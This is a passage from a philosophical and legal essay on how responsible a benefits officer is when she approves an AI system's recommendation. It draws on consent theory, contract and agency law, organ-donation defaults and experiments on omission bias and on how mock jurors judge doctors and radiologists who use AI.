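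Cova (2017), in *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Explanation Condition for Moral Responsibility*, replies to Swenson by making responsibility depend on explanation. This is promising because Jones's own decision explains his vote, while the sharks would explain why the child could not be saved whatever John decided. Capes and Swenson (2016) defend what they call the fine-grained response. Roughly, Jones is responsible for voting for A on his own, which he could have avoided, but not for the fact that he voted for A one way or another.

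The fine-grained response is attractive in the officer's case because reading the file was up to her whichever screen she saw, even though saving the benefit was not. We can blame her for not reading it without settling whether she is also responsible for the loss. That question matters more for compensation than for blame.

All these stories assume that the person does not know the outcome is certain. An officer who has watched colleagues reverse all her refusals may approve because she thinks refusing is pointless. The second reviewer then helps explain her approval, so she is no longer like Jones and probably deserves less blame. But if she notices the mismatched dates of birth, she still has a reason to refuse, because her refusal would leave a record that the claimant could use on appeal.

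### Deferring to a better judge

The officer might defend herself by saying that the system makes fewer mistakes than she does. Research on judges' overrides suggests that many people in her position would be right. Deferring can then be responsible, but only if she has actually decided to defer. An officer who follows the system without ever looking at its record is just lucky if that record turns out to be good.

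Hiring shows how hard it can be to tell whether a person or an AI system has better judgment. In a second version of Herbert's story, he puts April among his top three candidates and the system does not. Its ranking may reflect bias, or a tendency for people with her qualifications to leave soon for better jobs. Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue that without the system's reasons, either decision would be arbitrary, and Herbert would not be directly responsible for it. They accept that a track record could sometimes settle the disagreement, but in hiring it is often unclear whether a decision was a success, partly because the company never sees how well the people it rejected would have done.

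A system's good record also doesn't help when no option is better than the other. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang describes hard choices, in which each option is better in some respects, neither is better overall, and yet the two are not equally good. Choosing between a career in medicine and one in architecture may be like this. She thinks tossing a coin can be acceptable under ordinary uncertainty, but not in a hard choice. Whether to stop a benefit at once or write to the claimant first could be a hard choice, since stopping it may save public money and writing first may spare the claimant hardship. If so, the system's accuracy in matching earnings to people is no reason to let it make that choice.

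Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a defendant facing life in prison deserves a judge who understands what the sentence will mean for that person's life and endorses it as her own. A judge who merely reports an AI system's conclusion has not done this and so, in Susienka's view, fails to respect the defendant's dignity, even when the conclusion is correct. This is persuasive for life sentences, though less so for routine decisions, and accuracy also matters. An innocent defendant has little reason to prefer a sincere but mistaken judge to a more reliable machine. In principle, a judge can use the recommendation and still make the judgement her own. Susienka doubts that giving people the power to override recommendations will achieve this, because they face psychological and institutional pressure to go along.

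### Credit for an unread approval

Suppose the earnings really were the claimant's. The officer approves the stop without turning to page two, and it is the right decision. She seems to deserve no credit for that, although she would have deserved blame if it had been wrong, and this may look unfair.

But in both cases she approved a stop without checking it. That is a fault even when it does no damage, and whether anyone suffers from it is a matter of luck. She earns no credit for the correct result because her judgement had nothing to do with it. Zeiser makes a similar point about values. If the software happens to select for the same qualities in applicants that Susan values, its recommendation still does not express her judgement.

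A person can deserve credit for a result that was certain anyway. In *Responsibility Control Omissions*, Fischer (1997) describes Matthew, who could not have refused to help because any thought of refusing would have made him feel too guilty. Matthew helps without needing that guilt to move him, and he still deserves praise. An officer also deserves praise if he reads both pages, sees that the details match and approves a stop that a second reviewer would have approved anyway.

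Another asymmetry may explain why a click earns so little credit. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that doing good, unlike doing harm, has no special moral significance. If that is right, an officer who clicks to continue a deserved benefit earns little more credit than one who lets it continue by staying silent, whereas clicking to stop it may be worse than letting it stop.

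She can still deserve credit without reading every page. She might check a few hundred old cases, find that the system errs mainly when it matches people by name alone, and from then on read page two only in files matched that way. She would then deserve some credit for correct approvals in the files where she skipped page two, and some blame for a wrong one if she had checked too few old cases to know where the system errs.

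## When silence or a click expresses consent or endorsement

For each approval, the log shows a name, a time and the word "Approved", but not what the officer meant by it. An officer who tests the system on old cases before deciding which pages to skip may therefore leave the same record as one who never thinks about what to skip. What each officer deserves depends partly on what the approval expressed.

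### Acquiescence, endorsement and adoption

Suppose the benefits officer approves the stop on screen B at 3:12 p.m. In one version, she acquiesces, clicking only to clear her queue.

In another version, she reads page one, thinks about the size of the earnings, and then endorses the stop. She has made a judgement, although a mistaken one.

A third version is adoption, in which she treats stopping the payments as her own decision and expects to answer for it. If the claimant's sister calls her, she will explain why she stopped the money, not why the system did.

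Endorsement and adoption often go together, but neither requires the other. An officer can agree with a stop and still regard it as the system's decision. Another may think the rule on undeclared earnings is too harsh, apply it anyway, and defend the result as her own decision. The judge who jails a defendant at 20% risk because she fears wrongly overruling the algorithm neither endorses nor adopts the decision if she plans to tell critics that the algorithm made it.

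The click at 3:12 p.m. is the same in all three versions. A log of which pages the officer opened would narrow the possibilities, though she can open a page without reading it. Asking her after a complaint is not much better, because she may say she agreed in order to seem careful, or say she relied on the system in order to pass on the blame.

Whether the officer adopts the recommendation is partly up to her, but she cannot escape responsibility by approving it without adopting it. Her job makes her answerable to the claimant in every version. The versions differ in what she can honestly tell his sister: that she didn't consider the case, that she thought the earnings were his, or that she made the decision and got it wrong.

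### When silence counts as consent

On screen A, there may not even be a click to interpret. Philosophers have studied what silence can express mainly because of an old argument about whether citizens consent to their governments. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes tacit consent as consent given by acts or omissions that involve no explicit undertaking but amount to a morally significant choice. John Locke thought that people tacitly consented to a government by owning land in its territory, lodging there or merely travelling on its roads.

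Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, rejects this because consent has to be intentional, though it can be insincere. He still thinks silence can express consent. In his example, a company chairman announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, with compulsory attendance, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye", if five conditions hold. The table applies these conditions to the officer.

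| Condition | Screen A: the stop takes effect at 5 p.m. unless she objects | Screen B: one click confirms a pre-selected "Approve" |
|---|---|---|
| The situation clearly calls for consent, and she is aware of this | Fails if she has not seen the case or doesn't know that silence counts as approval | Usually met, because she must click before anything happens |
| She has a reasonable period in which to object and knows how to do it | Depends on when the case arrives and how many others come with it | Usually met, because the case waits |
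| She knows when that period ends | Met if the screen shows the deadline | Met if she knows the click is final |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Met if it takes a click, doubtful if it takes a long report | Met if she can easily change the selection |
| Objecting would not be extremely damaging to her | Usually met | Usually met |

On screen B, someone else selected "Approve" and the officer did not change it, so it is fair to ask whether leaving it selected meant anything. This is true even though the conditions are strictly about silence and she acts on this screen.

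Screen A is most likely to fail on awareness. If the officer is at home with flu when the deadline passes, her silence expresses nothing, even if the log records an approval in her name. She may also have too little time if many files arrive shortly before the deadline.

Minor consequences for objecting do not breach the condition about damage. Simmons thinks silence would not count as consent if members had to resign in order to object, but would still count if they merely feared the chairman might not give them a lift to the station. An officer who expects some awkward questions after a bad override is closer to the member who wants a lift, while one who expects to lose her job is closer to the member who must resign.

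Philosophers also disagree about the state of mind that consent requires. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, an online commentary, describes Raz's example of a park with a notice that anyone who enters must follow its rules. Visitors usually intend to enjoy the park, not to take on an obligation. Raz therefore requires a belief rather than an intention. The person must believe that her behaviour will change what someone else may or must do, and that it will do so because she acts with that belief. Screen A fits this account badly because the timer stops the benefit whether or not the officer believes anything about it.

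*Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) explores a looser idea in the context of government legitimacy, that tacit consent is the absence of active dissent. If the same idea were applied to screen A without further conditions, the officer's silence while sick with flu would count as approval.

Silence can meet all five of Simmons's conditions for consent without expressing endorsement. A board member who has no opinion about Tuesday consents to the new date by staying silent, and so does one who thinks it's a bad idea but can't be bothered to argue. The chairman can use the conditions to determine whether he may go ahead, but not whether anyone thought his proposal was good.

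Consent also justifies less in the benefits office than in the boardroom. According to Simmons, consenting gives someone else a right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act. A board member who consents gives up her own Tuesday morning, but the officer gives up nothing of her own. Her consent cannot make stopping the benefits any fairer to the claimant, who was never asked.

### Silence in contract law

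Courts usually hold that a person who ignores an offer has not accepted it. The United Nations convention on international sales states this rule expressly, and UNCITRAL (2004), the UN's trade-law commission, collected decisions applying it. According to Schlechtriem (1998), in *English Commentary on the UN Convention on the International Sale of Goods*, a seller cannot avoid the rule by stating in the offer that silence will count as acceptance. Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, points out that silence can have many causes and remains ambiguous even when the offer says how the seller will interpret it.

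American law has some exceptions. Davis (2017), in *Contracts in United States Common Law*, reproduces them from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the case law. Silence can amount to acceptance in these situations:

- Someone takes the benefit of a service that she could have refused, with reason to know that the provider expected payment.
- The offer allows acceptance by silence, and the silent person intends to accept.
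- Previous dealings, or something similar, make it reasonable to expect her to speak up if she does not want the deal.

A person who treats the offered goods as her own can also be bound.

Courts apply the exceptions with some care. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes a 2017 case in which Samsung argued that a phone buyer had agreed to arbitrate disputes because a brochure in the box said so. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, rejected this argument but accepted that silence may count as consent when a person has a duty to respond or keeps a benefit offered to her. In another case about a Samsung phone, the Ninth Circuit (2019) repeated the general rule that silence is not consent. By contrast, UNCITRAL reports that a New York federal court in 1992 treated a company's delay in objecting as acceptance, because its past dealings with the other company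 had created a duty to object promptly.

The officer has a duty to respond, so by analogy her silence on screen A could bind her. But a duty to respond doesn't show what a silent person thought. Of the three exceptions, only the one about offers that allow silence depends on whether the silent person intended to accept. The other two depend on what that person had reason to know or what the other side could reasonably expect. A court can therefore hold someone to a deal without finding that they agreed with it. Similarly, the office can hold the officer responsible for a stop she failed to prevent, but it cannot cite her silence as evidence that a human judged the stop to be right.

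### The pre-ticked box

The legal decision closest to screen B is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Planet49* (2019). In 2013 Planet49, a German gaming company, ran an online lottery. The entry form had two checkboxes below the name and address fields. The first allowed sponsors to contact entrants with offers, and people had to tick it to enter. The second was already ticked and allowed the company to store cookies, small files that would track what entrants looked at on advertisers' websites. A consumer federation sued the company.

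A German appeal court sided with the company over the cookies, reasoning that users would realise they could remove the tick and that the text was clear enough. Germany's highest civil court then asked the European court whether a tick that users had merely left in place was valid consent.

The European court ruled that a pre-ticked box was not valid consent to cookies. EU law required unambiguous consent and an "indication" of the user's wishes, which suggests that the user must do something. In 2009 lawmakers had also replaced a right to refuse cookies with a requirement that the user had given consent. The General Data Protection Regulation goes further, since its preamble expressly rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent.

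The court also reasoned that nobody can establish objectively whether someone who left a box ticked consented, because that person may not have read the text or even noticed the box. Some users may have read every word and been glad of better-targeted advertising, but their forms look the same as those of users who didn't. This practical problem arises well beyond cookies.

Planet49 also argued that users had acted by pressing the button to enter the lottery. The court replied that consent must be specific, so a click for one purpose does not show agreement to something else. Screen B meets this requirement better if its button only approves the stop. If the same button also brings up the next case, the officer may be pressing it to get through her queue, much as the users pressed theirs to enter the lottery.

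The ruling concerns people's control over their own data, so it does not decide what counts as a valid approval in a benefits office. Its reasoning is also limited, because a tick in a box that started empty shows that the user put it there, but people also tick empty boxes without reading. On screen C, the officer has to select "stop" herself, but she can do so without forming her own view.

### What donating means under each default

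A default can also change how other people interpret a decision. In 2012 Shai Davidai, Thomas Gilovich and Lee Ross asked Americans to rate what it meant to be an organ donor. Participants saw agreeing to donate as a more substantial act when the donor had opted in than when the donor had not opted out. They saw declining as a greater failure of responsibility under an opt-out system. People in opt-in Germany and opt-out Austria showed the same pattern.

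In another of their studies, participants compared organ donation with other good deeds. Under an opt-in policy, they placed it close to leaving half of one's wealth to charity. Under an opt-out policy, they placed it between letting someone go ahead in a queue and volunteering some time to help the poor, although the organs are worth just as much to the patient in either case.

Some people felt this difference strongly in the written comments that Miller, Currie and O'Carroll (2019) analysed for *If I donate my organs it's a gift*. The comments came from 923 people, mostly in Scotland, and were about what they would do under an opt-out law. Some of those who planned to register anyway wanted proof that the choice was theirs. The title comes from a 60-year-old woman who was already a donor but would withdraw under the new law, because she saw donating her organs as a gift and the state taking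 them without asking as theft.

The 205 people who planned to do nothing, and so become donors by deemed consent, had very different reasons. One woman hated paperwork. Another, aged 20, was not against doctors using her organs but didn't want to volunteer. A third woman had seen a kidney transplant transform her father's life after a three-year wait. They would look the same on the register, although the third woman clearly endorsed donation and the 20-year-old came closer to acquiescing. Over half of the 205 said they were already registered donors, so their silence would follow an earlier active choice.

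The survey cannot show how common each attitude is. The researchers recruited through social media and a university website, and four in five respondents were women. More importantly, they explained the new law before asking about it, so the sample could not include anyone who stays silent because they have never heard of it.

Families seem to draw a similar distinction. Miller and colleagues cite British figures for 2017–18 in which 92% of families agreed to donation when the dead person had actively registered, but only 52% did when no decision was recorded. Some of that gap may exist because people who register tend to come from families that favour donation. Even so, a grieving family can reasonably treat registration as better evidence of the person's wishes than silence.

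These findings suggest that people give little credit for accepting a default and see more meaning in opting out of it. If the same is true at work, an officer who lets a recommended stop go through will seem to have done very little, while one who overrides it will seem to have taken a stand. But the credit or blame they deserve depends on their reasons. The daughter of the transplant patient deserves more credit than people would usually give her for staying silent, and an officer who leaves "Approve" selected because she dislikes the claimant deserves more blame.

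### The case for presumed consent

Defenders of opt-out donation can reply that opt-in registration also misrepresents people's wishes. *Does changing defaults save lives?* notes that most people favour donation, so presumed consent makes it easier for their status to match what they want. *Presumed Dissent* (Williams, O'Donovan and Wilkinson, 2022) reports that before England's law changed, about 80% of people supported donation and 65% said they were willing to donate, but only 39% had registered.

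If everyone on the register was willing, the opt-in system was wrong about 26% of the population, who were willing but unregistered. If nobody had opted out, an opt-out system would have been wrong about as many as 35%. It would have made fewer mistakes than opt-in only if more than 9% of the population, all of them unwilling, had opted out. But some of the 35% were probably unsure and had no preference for the default to contradict. The 80% figure is weaker evidence for opt-out than it looks, because people can support organ donation without wanting to donate themselves. Many people would also think it worse to take organs from someone who objected than to miss a willing donor, although a patient on the waiting list might disagree.

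Willingness to donate also varies by body part. Williams and colleagues cite a 2019 American poll in which about 90% of people supported donation, but only 64% would give their hands and 47% their faces. British opt-out laws exclude many such novel transplants, so doctors still need explicit consent for them.

The strongest version of this defence does not require silence to be consent. Beraldo and Karpus (2021), in *Nudging to donate organs*, cite evidence that people in opt-out countries tend to know less about their own system than people in opt-in countries do. Someone who doesn't know the rule does not meet Simmons's awareness condition, so her silence cannot express consent. The default may still give her the outcome she would have chosen, and the state can then defend it as a good guess about her will.

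Beraldo and Karpus argue that a default can be defended as giving people what they want only if they had a fairly stable preference for the option before the default existed. That preference must also take account of everything that matters to them. A woman who wants to save lives but has a religious objection to donating organs doesn't have such a preference until she has weighed one against the other. The defence therefore works best when people want to donate but keep putting off the form. It fails when people stay with the default because they take it as expert advice, since the default is then shaping what they want.

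The officer's case mostly fails to meet these conditions. An AI recommendation is advice by design, and she has no preference about a particular file until she looks at it. Suppose that, after reading the files, she would agree with 98 of every 100 recommendations. Treating her silence as approval would then match her judgment 98 times, but the office employs her to catch the other two, and her silence doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

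## How people judge those who go along, and how responsible they feel

If the claimant appeals and the office discovers the mix-up, people will judge the officer, even if their only evidence is a log entry marked "Approved". Experiments can measure how responsible other people think someone is (attributed responsibility) and how responsible that person thinks she is (felt responsibility), but not how responsible she actually is, which depends on what she could have done and what she knew or should have known. For example, the officer could feel no responsibility for a stop she should have caught, or her colleagues could blame her for one she had no way of catching.

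### The omission effect

People tend to judge someone more leniently for letting harm happen than for causing it. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player due to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the house salad dressing. In one ending John recommends the dressing, while in another Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. In both, John hopes Ivan will be ill, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins.

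About 65% of the students rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one student rated silence as worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or says nothing, and the police fine an innocent driver. Here, 68% rated the silence as less immoral than the lie.

Spranca and colleagues called this "omission bias" because they saw no moral difference between the endings when John wanted the same thing in both. Whether it is a bias depends on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, which philosophers dispute. The students mostly justified their ratings by causation. Of the 26 who were more lenient towards John's silence and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said he played a larger part in causing the stomach ache when he recommended the dressing. Students who saw no difference sometimes mentioned duty instead, such as the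 witness's duty to tell the truth. People who think this way would presumably be little more lenient towards the officer for staying silent on screen A, since checking files is her job.

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 Americans. Each participant read only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare John's silence with his recommendation. Participants still rated harmful actions as more immoral than harmful omissions, by a little under half a standard deviation, and awarded more compensation to the victims of harmful actions.

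They also thought that people who acted had intended the harm more than people who stayed silent. This makes the result harder to interpret, because some of the leniency may come from doubt about what a silent person wanted. It also makes the experiment more realistic, because the officer's manager will see one case, not two side by side, and will have to guess what her silence meant.

The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pooled 21 samples and estimated an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be small or fairly large. There were some signs of publication bias, but the effect remained after most corrections for it. The effect also seemed to depend on the person's role, but there were too few studies to be sure.

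So people would probably blame the officer somewhat less for silence on screen A than for recording "stop" on screen D. The evidence is indirect, because John and the witness both knew what would happen and wanted it, while the officer was careless. People may judge careless silence differently from calculated silence.

### A button that does nothing

In *The omission effect in moral cognition*, DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011) found a way to eliminate the leniency. Kurzban describes one of their scenarios in the University of Pennsylvania's *Fun With Causality and Morality*. A train is heading for a person on the track, and someone in the control room can press a button to divert it safely. Another button, labelled "Maintain Route", is connected to nothing, so the train continues whether or not anyone presses it.

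Participants considered two cases in which a train kills a person on the track. In one, a man sees the danger and does nothing. In the other, a man presses a "Maintain Route" button, which has no effect on the train. Participants thought the man who did nothing should spend a few years in jail and the man who pressed the button about 22. They gave the same sentence to someone who killed a person by diverting a train that would otherwise have hit nobody.

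The two men who left the train alone received different sentences, so blame depends on more than causing harm. DeScioli and colleagues attribute the difference to evidence. Accusing someone is risky unless other people back the accusation, and standing still leaves little proof that a person chose to let the victim die, whereas pressing a button provides it.

A simpler explanation is that pressing the button shows a worse attitude. A man who stands still may have frozen or failed to understand the controls, whereas one who presses "Maintain Route" has understood them, decided against a rescue and made an extra effort to express that decision. If people blame whoever leaves a record, the officer's name in the log will count against her whatever she was thinking, but if they blame the attitude, they should blame her less when they learn that she clicks "Approve" 200 times a day.

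An approval click is most like the useless button when it changes nothing. Suppose screen A had a "Confirm" button that only recorded the officer's agreement, and the benefit stopped at 5 p.m. either way. If people reacted as they did to the train, they would blame an officer who pressed it far more than one who let the deadline pass, though the claimant would lose the same income.

The two cases are less alike on the ordinary screen B, where the benefit continues until somebody clicks. There the officer's click makes a difference, so people have another reason to blame her. But they can also infer less about her from it, because she has not seen the date of birth on page two, whereas the man in the control room can see the person on the track. Her click shows that she approved a stop, but not that she chose to let the wrong man lose his money. Clicking is also an ordinary part of her job,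 while pressing a useless button in an emergency is strange.

### Letting the clock run out

If people punish omissions less than actions, someone who expects punishment has a reason to choose an omission. DeScioli, Kurzban and John Christner tested this in a game with 225 people. One player, the owner, started with a dollar. Another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 cents or 90 cents of it. If the taker did nothing, a computer program took the whole dollar and gave the taker 85 cents. Doing nothing therefore left both players worse off than taking 90 cents.

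When nobody could punish the taker, 28% of takers let the time run out. When a third player could deduct up to 30 cents from the taker's earnings, 51% of takers let it run out. Third players deducted less from takers who did so, an average of 14.4 cents compared with 20.8 cents for taking 90 cents. In a follow-up where takers could reach the 85-cent outcome only by actively choosing it, the average deduction was 29.9 cents, about twice the deduction for reaching the same outcome by letting the time run out.

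Some takers may have run out of time because the threat of punishment gave them more to think about. But the proportion who ran out of time also rose, from 21% to 49%, in a second experiment that let takers split the money equally. The third players' leniency also gave takers a good reason to wait.

Screen A offers the officer the same way out. If she suspects that a stop is wrong but doesn't want an argument with her manager, she can let 5 p.m. pass and hope people will treat it as an oversight. The claimant may be less forgiving than the officer's colleagues. In the game, the third players rated letting the time run out as less wrong than taking 90 cents, but the owners, who had lost the money, rated the two about equally wrong.

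A pre-filled answer can also make wrongdoing easier. In an experiment by Nina Mazar and Scott Hawkins, reported in *Want honesty?* (2015), participants could earn more by giving false answers. They cheated most when the computer had already entered a better-paying false answer and they only had to leave it in place. They cheated less when they had to enter the false answer themselves, and almost nobody cheated when it meant overriding a true answer the computer had entered.

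The cheaters also responded more slowly than the others, so they probably had not just overlooked the false answers. Pre-filling seems to have changed what people were willing to do, as well as what they noticed. An officer under pressure to save money might never invent undeclared earnings, but she might leave a doubtful match in place if the system has already entered it. Unlike the participants, she gains nothing personally from the stop, so she would be less tempted. And if the system is right, the same reluctance to override it could discourage an officer from falsifying a record to help a friend.

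### Jurors and doctors who use AI

People judge the same act differently depending on whether it matched an AI system's advice. The best evidence comes from mock malpractice cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to read about a doctor treating a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

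*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with Americans and extended it to Germany. The table regroups both sets of results by the dose Ella received, so each row compares doctors who gave the same dose.

| Participants | Dose Ella received | The AI system recommended it | The AI system recommended the other dose | Difference |
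|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| Americans, 2020 | Non-standard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| Americans, 2023 | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| Americans, 2023 | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German laypeople, 2023 | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| German laypeople, 2023 | Non-standard | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.07 |

Within each American sample, the AI system's support raised the doctor's rating by the same amount whichever dose Ella received. This support affected the rating more than whether the dose was standard, which made a difference of 0.68 points in 2020 and 0.29 in 2023. The effect of the AI system's support was about a third as large in 2023 as in 2020, and it was weaker still among German laypeople. Jurors' views may have changed again since then, as AI has become more familiar.

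Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. For these physicians, the AI system's support made a statistically significant difference only when the dose was non-standard. A recommendation may protect a doctor most when she departs from normal practice and has no guideline to cite.

Some of this is reasonable, because the doctor who harmed Ella by rejecting the advice had ignored a correct warning, while the doctor who harmed her by following it had received no such warning. But the study has no version without an AI system, so it cannot show whether agreeing with the system reduces blame, disagreeing with it increases blame, or both.

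Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who was sued after missing an abnormality on a scan. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something an AI system correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. When the abnormality was bleeding in the brain, 72.9% of participants sided against the radiologist if the AI system had found it, compared with 50.0% if the system had missed it too, according to *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025).

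This is good evidence that overruling the AI counts against radiologists, at least before a mock jury. Radiologists may respond by ordering follow-up tests they think are unnecessary. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that these tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort.

Participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told how often the AI system makes mistakes. This is reasonable, because a warning is weaker evidence when the system raises many false alarms. A juror who knows only that the system was right this time is likely to overestimate how obvious it was that the radiologist should have heeded the warning.

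How people judge an error also depends on whether the professional reviewed the case before seeing the AI's result. In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, an AI system flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleeding. About 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

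The radiologist who read first resembles the officer on screen D, who records a decision before seeing the recommendation. But this radiologist also read the scan twice, so the experiment cannot show whether participants valued the independent judgement or the extra effort. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* suggests that interpreting the scan before seeing the AI system's interpretation might be enough. The participants were also judging someone who had overruled a correct system. An officer who decides first and then finds that a mistaken system agrees with her might get less credit for deciding first.

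### Punishing people who take bad advice

In the medical cases, participants only had to express an opinion. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants could give up some of their own money to punish real people who had behaved selfishly. Some of those people had first read advice, from an AI system or another person, that encouraged either selfishness or generosity.

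Participants punished selfish people less if the advice had encouraged selfishness than if there had been no advice, and more if the advice had encouraged generosity. The punishment was the same whether the advice came from an AI system or a person. But participants thought people who had followed selfish advice were more responsible if it came from an AI system.

A recommendation to stop the benefit might therefore spare the officer some punishment, but no more than the same advice from a colleague would. If the system had recommended "continue" and she had stopped the benefit anyway, she could expect harsher treatment than if she had received no recommendation. The comparison is limited because the advice in the experiment encouraged people to be selfish, whereas the officer's recommendation looks like a finding of fact. People may more easily forgive someone who relied on a factual mistake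 than someone who followed advice to take more money.

### How responsible the approver feels

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues also measured how responsible people felt. Its 274 participants could select all six of the actions on the screen, or only four, two or one of them. Those with one selectable action felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. They also felt they had done less to cause it and had known less about what was happening, though all the groups had watched the same flights. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two, four and six selectable actions.

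So people may need only one real alternative to feel responsible. The officer has one on all four screens, which suggests that pre-selecting "Approve" would not remove her sense of responsibility the way greying out "Refuse" might. But the experiment did not test this, because its software limited participants' choices and never selected an action for them.

The researchers also arranged the last flight so that every action led to a crash, then asked participants how responsible they felt. Participants with six selectable actions felt more responsible than those with one, although they could do no more to prevent the crash. They had no way of knowing that all six actions would fail. Their feelings reflected the choices they seemed to have, which do not always satisfy the control condition. An employer could exploit this by adding useless options so that staff feel responsible for outcomes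 they cannot change.

Other experiments suggest that working with an AI system makes people feel more responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine a two-member team that processes bank loans and makes a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI system, and the story did not say which member was at fault.

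In all four studies, participants held the human more responsible when the other member was an AI system. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale and appeared both when participants imagined being the human and when they judged somebody else. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI system as less autonomous, because it works within limits that others have set, and so saw the human as the one who could have questioned the decision.

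These results are compatible with the drone experiment. Faas and colleagues used the same AI system throughout and varied how much the human could decide, while Nyilasy and colleagues varied the human's partner without changing the human's freedom to decide. In both studies, people assigned more responsibility to whoever seemed free to choose. An officer who approves an AI recommendation could therefore feel more responsible than if a colleague had made it, but less responsible than if the system had left her more to decide.

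Nyilasy and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with evidence that people use AI systems to avoid responsibility. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 participants, who chose between donations to two charities. The pre-selected option paid for a mosquito net for one child, and the alternative paid for vitamin supplements for seven. Participants could choose for themselves or hand the decision over. They handed it over significantly more often when they could give it to an AI system than to another person.

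Hüholt and Szech attribute part of this to a wish to shift responsibility. Participants also rated the AI system's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, especially if the donation was real. They seem to have persuaded themselves that the system was competent so that they could hand it an unpleasant choice.

The difference may come from when and why people think about responsibility. Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' study read about a mistake that had already happened in an imaginary bank, and they gained little by blaming the software. Hüholt and Szech's participants had a real decision ahead of them and a way to avoid it. The officer faces both situations at different times. A long queue gives her a reason to think well of the system, but when the claimant's sister calls, she may find it hard to believe a computer program is to blame.

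Results also conflict on whether people blame an AI system more for their own mistakes than for other people's. A 2024 study by Dong and Bocian, cited by Hüholt and Szech, found that they do. In Nyilasy and colleagues' last study, when the partner was an AI system, participants gave themselves less responsibility than they gave another person in the same position (55.6 points compared with 64.1). But the gap was just as large when the partner was human (45.3 compared with 55.1), so participants seem to have been excusing themselves in general rather than using the AI system as a scapegoat.

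### Feeling responsible and deciding well

Suppose one officer wrongly stops a benefit because someone has removed page two from the file, and she feels terrible for weeks. Another officer has both pages but makes the same mistake because she doesn't read the second, and she feels fine because "Approve" was already ticked. The first officer would score higher on a survey of felt responsibility, but the second deserves more blame because she could easily have found the mistake. Colleagues who know only that the first officer was upset and apologised may also blame the wrong person more.

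The drone experiment does not support the plausible idea that feeling responsible is useful because it makes people more careful. Participants who could select only one action felt the least responsible and made the best decisions, because the software had already removed the wrong actions. Among the other groups, having more options made no significant difference to accuracy. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require human oversight when a safer design undermines the overseer's responsibility and the human adds little.

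## Ratification: how the law treats approval of another's act

Courts have long considered when approving someone else's act makes it one's own, mainly under the doctrine of ratification. If someone acts on another person's behalf without authority and the other person later assents, the law treats the act as if she had authorised it from the start. Judges have had to decide whether silence can count as assent and how much a person must know about what she is approving. The benefits officer's case raises both questions, though ratification fits it only loosely.

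The American rules on ratification are in sections 4.01 to 4.08 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that courts often follow.

### An order for chairs

Suppose a hotel manager is authorized to spend up to $5,000 on furniture. He orders $20,000 worth of chairs in the hotel's name, with a three-year maintenance contract. Nothing the owner said or did gave the supplier reason to think the manager could spend that much, so the order does not bind her.

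She can bind herself by ratifying it. Section 4.01 requires assent, or conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption of assent. An email saying "fine" is enough, and so is putting the chairs in the dining room when she knows how they got there. She doesn't have to tell the supplier. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, writes in *Ratification* that in American law a note in her own files could prove that she ratified.

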